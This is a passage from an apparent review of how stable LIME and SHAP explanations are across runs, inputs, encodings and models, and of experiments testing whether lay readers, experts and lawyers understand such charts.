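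Neural networks and support vector classifiers produced the least stable explanations. Some of the instability may come from poor models. On breast tumour data, the support vector classifier was right in only 63% of cases, while the other five classifiers were right in at least 93%. Nobody would use such a classifier in a hospital, so its explanations are weak evidence of what doctors would encounter.

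In 2017, Lundberg and Lee compared how much each method's estimates varied when repeated. They used two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. For one input to each tree, they estimated one feature's attribution 200 times at each of several sample sizes. With the same number of queries to the model, Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates than an older method that samples orders in which to add features. LIME's estimates could differ substantially from the SHAP values, as expected, because LIME measures something else. The test covers only one feature of each tree, so it doesn't show how large the spread usually is.

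In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, dividing each photograph into the same patches every time. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the runs agreed on the order of the ten patches with the largest average weights. W is 0 if there is no agreement and 1 if the order is the same every time. LIME's average W was 0.889, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs.

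That is much steadier than LIME was in the GLIME tests, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The settings also differed. Lindl and colleagues generally kept LIME's defaults, which avoided the near-zero weights in the GLIME tests. LIME's reputation for instability on images therefore depends partly on how researchers configured it.

### A slightly different input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured input stability with a *local Lipschitz estimate*. It compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input, and takes the worst case among nearby inputs:

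L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within a distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. Suppose two patients' records are 0.1 apart, and the attributions are +0.20 and −0.10 for one patient and +0.05 and +0.10 for the other. The attributions differ by 0.15 and 0.20, so the explanations are √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25 apart, and the ratio is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5.

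Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on artificial data with two features. Explanations of a linear classifier were stable, but those of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points, and the two methods often disagreed. They then explained random forests trained on standard datasets and searched around each test record for the neighbour whose explanation differed most. Some almost identical records had very different explanations. In a test on handwritten digits, random noise hardly changed the model's confidence but could greatly change LIME's explanation.

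These are worst cases, so they don't show how often two similar patients would get different charts. LIME's random draws can also inflate the ratio. If two runs on the same record typically differ by 0.01, two records 0.001 apart will get a ratio of about 10, even if the model treats them identically. Researchers can separate this randomness from sensitivity to the record itself by averaging many runs for each record before comparing records.

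LIME's bins can cause abrupt changes that averaging does not remove. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the bar was about +3 points in the third bin and +20 in the top one. If the boundary between these bins is at 145, raising the pressure from 145 to 146 lengthens the bar by about 17 points, while the predicted risk rises by half a point.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise that matters in only some pictures. Someone debugging the model needs to see the noise in the explanation. But if the user also wants to learn about the objects, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the explanation should leave the noise out and may need to be more stable than the model.

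A doctor deciding whether to rely on a single prediction has needs closer to those of the person debugging the model. If one extra point of cholesterol makes a model switch from relying on blood pressure to relying on age, a smoothed chart would hide the switch from the doctor, who would lose a good reason to doubt the prediction.

Some researchers now take the instability of both methods for granted. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, left LIME and SHAP out of their experiments because of their "known instability". But one of the works they cite for this is about how developers can deliberately build models that mislead both methods. Auditors should worry about such models, but that problem does not mean that explanations of ordinary models vary.

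### Unrealistic perturbations

LIME's results depend on which invented records, or perturbations, it sends to the model. Burger tested this on census data with a random forest that used six features, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger first drew perturbations from the 150 most similar real records (*joint resampling*), which kept combinations of values that occur in real people. Burger then shuffled each column of those perturbations separately, which broke up the combinations.

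Shuffling changed the coefficients about three times as much as drawing a new sample from the same 150 records, but the average squared difference between the surrogate and the model on real, nearby people barely changed, from 0.00642 to 0.00656.

Burger also measured how realistic the perturbations were. A detector flagged a record as anomalous if it was farther from its nearest real neighbours than 90% of real records are. It should therefore flag about 10% of real records, and it flagged 10.1% of a separate set of them. It flagged 4.2% of the records from joint resampling and 35.9% of those from LIME's own generator.

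An anomalous record is unusual but not necessarily impossible. Only 0.2% of LIME's perturbations broke a physical limit, such as the 168 hours in a week, and 4.5% fell outside the population that the dataset covers, for example because the invented person was too young. Burger had turned binning off, so these percentages do not apply directly to LIME's default settings for tables.

With LIME's own generator, the surrogate's disagreement with the model rose to 0.0172, more than 2.5 times the figure for joint resampling. Unrealistic records may have contributed, but LIME also samples from the whole population, while Burger tested the fit on each person's 50 nearest neighbours. A surrogate fitted to a wider range of people would probably do worse on that test even if every perturbation were realistic.

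Independent sampling produces the most unusual combinations of values when features are strongly correlated. In data on breast tumours, a tumour's average radius almost determines its perimeter. When Burger added noise to the two separately, 66% of the resulting combinations were unusual, compared with 12% when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, both figures were about 7%.

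Noise that preserves correlations can still produce impossible values. In a test with five numerical census features, both kinds of noise produced impossible values in about 73% of records. Most of these records had negative capital gains or losses. If a person's gains and losses are both zero, symmetrical noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative three times out of four.

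More realistic perturbations don't necessarily give steadier explanations either. Lindl and colleagues used a generative model to fill hidden patches of a photograph with plausible background. The images became much more natural by a standard measure, but agreement between runs fell slightly, from 0.889 to 0.852. The researchers suggest this is partly because the generated background for a patch depends on which other patches are hidden, whereas LIME's usual replacement colour for a patch is always the same.

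Hiding patches with a replacement colour, the simpler method, can make LIME repeat the same mistake. Lindl and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing the colour for a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME never ranked the plaster as the most important patch. It did when they used the generated background instead. A replacement colour close to the original can hide too little, as with a nearly uniform patch of an X-ray, and rerunning LIME would not reveal this.

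### Different regions of a page

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied the regions that LIME hides in scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They compared Quickshift and SLIC, two standard algorithms that group similar neighbouring pixels, with boxes around the printed text, a grid of 16 rectangles, and text boxes combined with a much finer grid. They ran LIME repeatedly, keeping the model and the division of each page fixed.

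| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Fit of the surrogate (R²) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.090 |

To compute the deletion score, the researchers blacked out regions from highest to lowest LIME weight and recorded the model's confidence as they did so. A low score means that confidence fell quickly, so the top regions did affect the model's prediction.

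The 4 × 4 grid gave the most repeatable explanations but the worst deletion score in the table. With only 16 regions, LIME has few coefficients to estimate, but a rectangle covering a sixteenth of a page may combine an important line of text with a lot of irrelevant material. Quickshift was much less stable than SLIC, but its surrogate fitted the model better.

The choice of regions also determined whether LIME could expose a fault in the model. Many documents in this dataset have printed identification codes that reveal their category, and classifiers learn to use them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents and found that LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. An analyst using SLIC would have missed the classifier's use of the code in most of these documents,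 even though the SLIC explanations were fairly stable.

### Different encodings and different models

SHAP values can change when an analyst prepares the data differently. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, grouped people's ages into bands and trained a new model on each version of the data. The models predicted whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. Grouping could move age by as many as 20 places in a person's SHAP ranking. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. With narrower bands, age regained importance.

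Part of this change is correct. If a model's only information about age is that someone is under 50, it can't distinguish a 20-year-old trainee from a 45-year-old manager by age, so it has to rely more on other features. The largest shifts in rank may also matter less than they appear to. The dataset has only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts each category, such as each occupation, separately. Many of those categories may have attributions close to zero, where a tiny change can shift the rank a lot.

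Equally accurate models can also have different explanations. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model and a support vector classifier to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from those who had not. The models used ten features of 1,500 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and were about equally accurate.

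The global SHAP rankings differed between the four models. Body mass index came third for the boosted trees, seventh for the support vector classifier and last for the other two. So at most the top two features can be the same in all four models, although Salih and colleagues say the top three are.

For one participant, even the direction of LIME's bars differed between models. Alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in the logistic regression and the support vector classifier, and against one in the other two models. Body mass index counted towards a heart attack only in the boosted trees. Repeated runs would show how much of this disagreement is sampling error.

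*Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods* (2023) reports a similar result for SHAP, which produced a different list of features for each of five models, although all had an accuracy of about 0.84. The paper attributes the differences to the way each model handles correlated features. Body mass index and waist-to-hip ratio, for example, carry some of the same information, so one model may rely on the first and another on the second, and both may predict equally well. Faithful explanations of the two models should then differ.

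To measure this dependence, Salih and colleagues repeatedly removed the top feature, retrained the model and recorded how much the order of the remaining features changed. A lower score means a steadier order. In data on the satisfaction of 500 airline passengers, the score was 0.231 for boosted trees and 0.445 for a decision tree. Because each step involves a new model, the score reflects the model's stability as well as SHAP's.

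Such disagreement is another reason for doctors not to read the bar for alcohol as evidence of how alcohol affects the patient, since an equally accurate model may use alcohol in the opposite way.

### A steadier method can be less accurate

Researchers can measure stability by comparing explanations with one another, but to measure accuracy they need to know the correct explanation. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, therefore used logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough to read directly. In both, the log-odds of a prediction are a sum with one term for each feature. In logistic regression, each term is the feature's coefficient multiplied by its value. They treated these terms as the true attributions.

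The experiments tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and *local permutation importance* (LPI) on 20 datasets. LPI replaces one feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in the output. The table shows each method's average Lipschitz estimate and how well its ranking of features matched the true ranking under three ways of scaling the data.

| Model and method | Lipschitz estimate (lower is steadier) | Rank correlation with the truth: standardized data | Data scaled to between 0 and 1 | Robust scaling |
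|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: LIME | 2.17 | 0.497 | 0.150 | 0.315 |
| Logistic regression: SHAP | 0.172 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.618 |
| Logistic regression: LPI | 0.191 | 0.550 | 0.165 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes: LIME | 2.621 | 0.552 | 0.641 | 0.596 |
| Naive Bayes: SHAP | 0.441 | 0.401 | 0.414 | 0.401 |
| Naive Bayes: LPI | 0.896 | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.628 |

On standardized data, LIME's explanations changed far more with the input than SHAP's, but LIME's rankings were closer to the true rankings on average. LIME also did better than both other methods on two other measures of similarity to the true terms. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that researchers should assess stability and accuracy separately.

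To compute the Lipschitz estimates, the researchers in this study added noise from a standard normal distribution to each record, which typically moved a standardized feature by about one standard deviation. The estimates therefore compare explanations for substantially different records, not for nearly identical patients. The true attributions of such records differ too, so even a perfect explanation would have an estimate above zero, and the lowest score is not necessarily the best.

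Which method is more accurate also depends on the scaling. For logistic regression, SHAP was more accurate than LIME under both alternatives to standardization, although scaling hardly affected how well the models predicted. One reason is that the "true" terms depend on where each feature has its zero. If the log-odds rise by 0.05 per year of age, the age term for a 60-year-old patient is 3.0 when the scale starts at birth, but 0.5 when it starts at an average age of 50. Both versions can give the same prediction because the model's constant term offsets the difference.

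There is another reason to be cautious about SHAP's low scores. When a model's output is a sum of one term per feature and both methods use the same reference data, exact SHAP and LPI scores have the same size and opposite signs, so they should rank features identically. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues had no explanation for LPI's better results. The gap probably comes from the reference data, from how the software estimated the SHAP values, or from datasets with more than two classes. The experiment shows that the less stable method can be more accurate, but it doesn't establish that LIME is generally more accurate than SHAP.

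Amparore and colleagues found a similar split when they explained why a random forest classified someone as a frequent user of caffeine. SHAP gave the same four features in all 50 runs, while LIME's list varied. But when the researchers used each explanation to classify invented people similar to this one, LIME's classifications matched the model's better, scoring 0.762 out of 1 compared with 0.375 for SHAP's.

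They acknowledge that this test may favour LIME, which fits its surrogate to the same kind of neighbourhood. They also had to convert the SHAP values into a linear model, which SHAP doesn't provide. On the case itself, SHAP's four features came closer to the model's output than LIME's did.

They also tested whether a reader could use an explanation to change the model's decision. For an invented 49-year-old smoker, they changed the three features with the largest SHAP values, including lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. The predicted risk fell from 0.81 to about 0.49, just below the threshold for "at risk". They chose this example because it worked well. In the data on drug use, neither LIME nor SHAP explanations reliably showed how to change the decisions of neural networks, support vector classifiers or nearest-neighbour models, even though the SHAP values were perfectly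 repeatable.

### When the variation is large and when it is minor

Both methods give stable explanations of linear models, where they are least needed because the coefficients can be read directly. Amparore and colleagues tested more complicated models by training neural networks of increasing size on heart-risk data and explaining 500 cases. The top four features tended to become less stable as the networks grew, though not at every step, and some small networks also had unstable explanations. Explanations were about as unstable for correctly classified cases as for misclassified ones, so a stable explanation is not a sign that the prediction is right.

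How much explanations vary also depends on the number of features or regions. In the document experiment, more perturbations made LIME more consistent, but pages with many regions needed far more than pages with few. With about ten features and thousands of perturbations, sampling error is usually minor and mostly affects the order of features with similar effects. The error can be large enough to change most of the features on a short chart when there are hundreds of measurements or image patches and only about a thousand perturbations, as happened with LIME in the sepsis example.

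The analyst's choices can matter more than sampling error. In Burger's census experiment, drawing a new sample from the same neighbourhood changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the columns changed it in 20%, and switching from joint resampling to LIME's own generator changed it in 90%. A hospital that draws more perturbations reduces only the sampling error. The doctor may then see the same top feature every time, even though another reasonable way of drawing the perturbations would have produced a different one.

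## Experiments with people without machine-learning training

Rerunning an explanation shows how much it varies, but not how readers interpret it. The papers that introduced LIME and SHAP both included experiments with people. Ribeiro and colleagues gave LIME explanations to crowd workers and students, while Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP values with how crowd workers divided credit in two small puzzles.

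### Spotting a bad text classifier

The LIME experiments used the newsgroup classifier that had learned to recognize atheist posts partly from fragments of message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts, at 94.0% against 88.6%. But on 1,638 web pages, half about atheism and half about Christianity, the original scored 57.3%, not much better than chance, while the second version scored 69.0%.

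The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each person saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the test had 100 participants. People were good at choosing the cleaned classifier in every version, even though the other one had higher held-out accuracy. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes.

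It also mattered which posts people saw. Ribeiro and colleagues compared random posts with posts chosen by *submodular pick*, a procedure that looks for a small set of explanations covering as many important words as possible. It first scores each word j across all the explanations:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the word's LIME weight in post i. A word with a weight of 0.2 in each of 20 posts scores 2, while a word with a weight of 0.25 in a single post scores 0.5. The procedure then adds posts one at a time, each time choosing the post whose explanation adds the highest total score from words not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Participants chose the right classifier much more often with these posts than with random ones.

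In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten posts, with ten explanatory words per post, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. Ten people did this in the first round, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of those, which produced 50 classifiers, and five more worked on each of the 50, which produced 250 in the third round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took about 11 minutes of human work.

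Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. With submodular pick, workers removed about 200 words from each series of classifiers. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these words, and all of them chose 68, so they largely agreed on which words were irrelevant.

Lay readers did well in these tests, but the conditions suited LIME. The fault appeared as words that plainly have nothing to do with religion, and the people in the choice test knew that one classifier was better than the other. A doctor usually has only one model to judge. Neither test measured how often people would find fault with a sound classifier. No group deleted words without LIME's lists, so it is unknown how much LIME helped. Both tests also concerned the classifier as a whole, and a person who can judge that well may still be unable to tell whether a single prediction is right.

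Ribeiro and colleagues ran their best-known experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, rather than with lay people, because the task required some familiarity with misleading correlations. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom.

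The students first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using snow or the background. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The experiment shows that LIME can help people who already know that a classifier may rely on the background. People who don't know this might take the highlighted snow for a harmless detail.

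### Dividing the credit in two puzzles

Lundberg and Lee asked crowd workers to explain the outputs of two very simple models, then checked which method's attributions came closest to the workers' answers. They did not test whether people could read a SHAP chart. For one model, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between a patient's two symptoms, fever and cough. For the other, 52 people divided $5 in winnings among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. The men had won $1 for each correct answer by the highest scorer among them.

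SHAP divides the winnings into $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4 alone, so they share it equally, and only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. For each puzzle, they compared the methods with the most common answer, but they do not report in the main text what share of participants chose it.

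The sickness score is a weak test of whether people agree with SHAP. Anyone who halves the score of 2 gets SHAP's +1 and +1 without considering what either symptom does alone. The winnings are a better test because a person has to think about what each man would have earned without the others.

LIME's poor result also depends on its settings. With a very narrow kernel, its coefficients for the three men approach $1, $0 and $0, because removing the first man from the full group costs $1 and removing either of the others costs nothing. If LIME gives every combination of men equal weight, the coefficients are $3, $2 and $0, the same as SHAP's. The same holds for the sickness score. The participants' answers are therefore evidence against a particular choice of kernel, not against fitting a linear surrogate.

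The wording of the task also favoured SHAP. Participants had to divide credit for a result, which is the problem Shapley's rule was designed to solve. Asking what would happen to the sickness score if the fever went away would have favoured LIME with a narrow kernel.

Lundberg and Lee explicitly assume that a good explanation should agree with one from a person who understands the model. This is reasonable for a model with two or three inputs, but nobody can apply the test to a random forest, because nobody understands one well enough to supply the human explanation. The experiment supports the claim that SHAP formalizes a common idea of fair shares. It does not test whether readers can infer the model's behaviour from those shares, which would require an experiment in which people read the charts.

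### LIME and SHAP compared on the same tasks

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 46 participants who had experience in machine learning or data science, although 34 of them had never used explanation methods such as LIME. If these participants struggled with a chart, readers without machine-learning or data-science experience would probably struggle more.

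Jalali and colleagues used a neural network that sorted Boston apartments into low, medium and high prices based on five features. In a trial run, people had relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the chart, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This made the test a purer measure of chart reading, but it also kept participants from using the background knowledge that is supposed to make explanations useful to a doctor. Twenty-four people saw LIME charts and 22 saw SHAP charts. A correct answer earned two points, a wrong answer lost one, and "I do not know" scored zero.

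The first task measured comprehension. Participants studied explanations of three low-price apartments, then answered questions about how the features affected two new ones. The model was confident about the first new apartment, while the second lay closer to its decision boundary. In the next task, participants saw one explained apartment from each price class and predicted the model's output for two others, both of which the model misclassified. Finally, they saw more explanations, including some for misclassified apartments, and answered the same questions about those two again.

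In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision-Support System in Medical Domain*, Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people from a university, all without medical training, to decide whether images from a swallowed capsule camera showed bleeding. Fifty-four had a background in science or technology, and about half had heard of explainable AI.

Each group of 20 participants used LIME, SHAP, or *Contextual Importance and Utility* (CIU), which measures how much the model's output can vary when one part of the input changes. Participants judged 16 images without help, then judged the same images with the important areas marked. They did not see the model's answer. In the last task, they looked at 12 explained images, five of which had incorrect explanations, and said whether each explanation was correct.

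The table gives the direct comparisons between LIME and SHAP from the two experiments. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equivalent. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | LIME | SHAP | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments: comprehension score, both cases | 11.42 | 13.73 | 0.12 |
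| Apartments: comprehension, confident case only | 5.42 | 8.18 | below 0.01 |
| Apartments: score for predicting the model | 6.38 | 5.64 | 0.58 |
| Apartments: the same after further examples | higher | lower | 0.03 |
| Medical images: correct decisions out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 0.37 |
| Medical images: explanations judged correctly out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 0.83 |
| Medical images: satisfaction from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 0.01 |
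| Medical images: minutes to complete the study | 15.6 | 23.2 | 0.01 |
| Medical images: people who said they understood | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 1.00 |

SHAP did better on comprehension of the confident case and on satisfaction, while LIME did better on time and on predicting the model's output after further examples. The other outcomes, including the quality of people's decisions, did not differ significantly. With about 20 people per group, only a large difference was likely to reach significance, so these results do not show that the methods are equally good.

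SHAP's advantage in comprehension disappeared near the decision boundary. Its readers scored 8.18 for the confident case but only 5.55 for the case near the boundary, a significant drop, while LIME's readers scored 5.42 and 6.00. One possible reason is that the scale changed from one SHAP plot to the next, so features with tiny contributions could still have long bars. Several readers complained about this. But Jalali and colleagues used only one apartment of each kind, so any other difference between the two could have caused the drop. LIME's low score for the confident case came largely from people who answered "I do not know" to a question about one feature.

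Participants struggled to predict the model's output with either method. SHAP readers correctly predicted the model's price class in 15 of 44 attempts (34%) and LIME readers in 20 of 48 (42%). Random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time. Most SHAP readers worked out the apartment's true class but did not realize that the model had misclassified it.

After the further explanations, the figures rose to 52% for SHAP and 65% for LIME. Jalali and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with examples of errors and of cases near the boundary. The advice is sensible, but some of the improvement may have come from practice, because participants were answering the same questions a second time and no group repeated them without the new material. The evidence that LIME benefited more is weak. The difference was significant for the overall score but not for the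 number of correct predictions (p = 0.20), and one result at p = 0.03 is unremarkable among more than a dozen significance tests.

Neither LIME nor SHAP significantly changed the accuracy of participants' decisions about the medical images. With explanations, the average score out of 16 rose from 13.95 to 14.15 in the LIME group and fell from 14.05 to 13.40 in the SHAP group. Participants already got about 14 right without explanations, which left little room to improve. But they saw the explanations on their second look at the same images, so practice should have helped.

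People were also poor at noticing incorrect explanations. Someone who called all 12 explanations correct would have scored 7, and the LIME and SHAP groups both averaged below 9. The CIU group averaged 10.25, which was significantly higher than the LIME group's score but not the SHAP group's on the usual two-sided test. Kary Främling, who worked on the study with Knapič, developed CIU, so a team without that connection needs to repeat the result.

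The methods also used different displays. LIME and CIU outlined the areas that supported one answer, while SHAP coloured areas for and against both answers in green and red. This difference may be why people took longer with SHAP and liked it more than LIME. A hospital that can draw LIME and SHAP results in the same style can't learn much from either finding about which calculation to use.

### Feeling that one understands

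In the apartment experiment, Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of the two comprehension cases had been harder. Fifteen chose the first and said the second was clearer now that they knew how to use the charts. But none of the 15 had answered the questions about the second apartment correctly.

Readers' confidence matched their comprehension better with SHAP than with LIME. Confident SHAP readers tended to score well. Among LIME readers, the median comprehension score was 14 for those with moderate confidence, 10 for the most confident and 11 for the least confident. More experienced people did better with SHAP, but less experienced people did better with LIME, apparently because they took more time.

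Satisfaction was no more reliable as a sign of correct decisions in the medical-image experiment. Among participants shown SHAP explanations, those who were more satisfied tended to make more correct decisions (a rank correlation of 0.48), while among those shown LIME explanations, the more satisfied tended to make fewer (−0.52). Knapič and colleagues suggest that people who could see LIME's shortcomings were also better at the task. They may be right, but they calculated 42 such correlations on groups of 20, and about two would be expected to reach significance by chance.

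Psychologists use the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's tendency to believe they understand something far more deeply than they do. Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people reading additive local explanations, a family that includes SHAP, and observed that readers drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single cases. For example, a person who sees that age raised one patient's predicted risk may conclude that age always raises it, although age may lower the predicted risk for another patient.

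Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of overreach with 200 participants. They distinguished the information an explanation gives from the information it leaves out. For example, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would produce a different result. It does not show which features matter most to the model, but a reader may easily assume that the features it includes are the most important.

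Participants saw four kinds of explanation: a description of the model itself, a picture of its decision boundary, a counterfactual, and a chart of feature importance. For each one, they judged a statement that the explanation supported and another that it could not settle, and reported how confident they were. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, both simple enough to read directly, so the explanations were certain to be accurate. If a participant drew a false conclusion, a bad approximation of the model could not have caused it.

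Feature importance and the picture of the boundary were the easiest explanations to understand but also the most misleading. People correctly read what these explanations showed and then inferred things the explanations did not show. Participants who recognized an explanation's limits were less confident than those who overlooked them.

Xuan and colleagues did not use LIME or SHAP output, so their results do not measure how often people misread a waterfall plot. But a chart of feature importance is closely related to a waterfall plot, and the pattern they found matches the natural mistake of reading a SHAP value for age as a forecast of what would happen at another age. Their results also cast doubt on evaluating explanations by asking users whether they were clear. A hospital that chose its charts by such ratings might well select the format that staff most often overinterpret.

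### Adding context, exploration and text

If a SHAP chart alone leaves readers confused or overconfident, designers can try adding help. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) did this in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, using a scenario in which an imaginary driver named Marianne wants to know how a model set the price of her car insurance. Their 80 participants, aged 18 to 35, knew little about insurance or AI.

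Four groups of 20 people all saw SHAP values on cards, one for each feature, with the effect on the price in red or green. The first group also got context: an introduction to how the system sets prices, an insurance expert's note on why each feature matters, and a card explaining that the model does not use gender. The second could explore by sorting the cards in different ways and looking up the price for a different car or another changed detail. The third had both kinds of help, and the fourth had neither.

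Participants then answered 22 questions with "true", "false" or "I don't know" while they still had the screen in front of them.

| Interface | Average correct answers out of 22 |
|---|---|
| SHAP cards only | 14.37 |
| With exploration | 14.32 |
| With context | 15.90 |
| With both | 15.05 |

People who had only the cards missed about a third of the questions, even though the answers were available on the screen. Someone guessing "true" or "false" every time would expect to get 11 right. The two interfaces with context averaged about one more correct answer than the two without, a difference Bove and colleagues describe as close to significant. Context did significantly increase satisfaction.

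Exploration also made people more satisfied, but it did not raise their scores, perhaps partly because of the questions used. Participants had to say which features affected the price, in which direction, and whether the effect would be the same for another person. They did not have to give the price after a change, which the exploration pages were best suited to show.

Another approach is to have a language model explain the plots in words. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built software that sends SHAP values and plots to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with descriptions of the features and the model's purpose. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five lay people and two doctors rated the plots alone, the plots with a generic explanation from ChatGPT, and the plots with an explanation from the new software. On a scale from 1 to 5, the lay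 people's average ratings were 1.55, 2.64 and 3.28.

Five people are too few to establish a difference of that size, and the ratings measure only how well people felt they understood. The low score for the plots alone still matters because many developers would give patients these charts. The two doctors gave the plots 3.25 and saw less benefit in the added text.

The generated text also goes beyond what the model's output supports. For one patient, ChatGPT wrote that a high level of the enzyme GGT had pushed the prediction towards liver disease and added that the cause might be alcohol use. The model had no data on the patient's drinking, only laboratory results and basic facts such as age and sex. A doctor would recognize the remark as general medical knowledge, but a patient could easily believe that the model had detected heavy drinking. During development, ChatGPT also confused the model's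 average output with the prediction for the individual patient, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to the prompt to prevent this. They did not test whether readers could answer questions about the model correctly.

Wording cannot help much if readers do not know what the features are. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, therefore changed the model's features instead of the chart. They asked members of the public how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about predicting smoking from medical measurements. For each dataset they trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable features from a longer list of informative ones. In the smoking data,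 the second model used age and weight in place of the enzyme GTP and serum creatinine.

The change hardly affected accuracy. For smoking, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for smokers and non-smokers) was 75.5% with the understandable features and 75.4% with the others. Rossberg and colleagues then turned the SHAP values into sentences and showed them to 119 people. About half rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations using the understandable features scored 1.03 points higher in the telephone data and 0.08 points higher in the smoking data, but neither difference was significant.

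The other participants saw two explanations of the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the explanation with the understandable features in 185 of 300 choices about telephone customers and 200 of 300 about smokers, and both results were significant. However, people may notice a difference between two explanations side by side that they would miss if they saw only one, as a patient does in practice.

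This study also measured how well people thought they understood. A reader can know what "height" means without knowing why a model would use it to predict smoking, and a familiar word may make that gap harder to notice. Rossberg and colleagues suggest measuring actual comprehension next.

### Lawyers reading SHAP plots

Lawyers may have to rely on an explanation without any training in machine learning, for instance to help a client challenge a decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on European data protection law to judge explanations of a rejected loan application. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They took the role of a bank's legal adviser and considered whether a customer could understand and contest the decision.

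All nine saw a global SHAP plot, and most found that it did not help them understand the decision. It contained nothing about the individual customer, and one expert could not see how to use it to argue that the customer was creditworthy. Another wrote, "I would need additional training to understand and interpret the explanation". A third suspected that the plot was misleading, because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. This expert had noticed, without help, that changing something associated with an outcome need not change the outcome.

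Eight of the experts also saw local SHAP plots, which got a more mixed reception. Comments ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and several people wanted plain written text instead of a chart. The experts were divided on whether a customer could use the plots to contest a decision. One thought even a customer who did not understand the plots would at least see where to ask further questions. Most considered the plots inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair.

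State and colleagues chose their participants for their expertise and do not claim that the views are representative. They recorded what the experts believed they understood and what the experts expected an average bank customer to understand, but did not test either. The study is most useful for the specific difficulties it uncovered. The remark about training came from one person and concerned the global plot, so it does not show that lawyers in general need training to read a local one. Training would not resolve the complaint that a global plot omits the customer, because a global plot describes the model's overall behaviour, not one customer's result.

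### When two explanations do not match

None of these experiments showed participants explanations of the same prediction from two separate runs, so they don't establish whether people would notice that LIME's top feature had changed, trust the model less, or just pick the chart that suited them.

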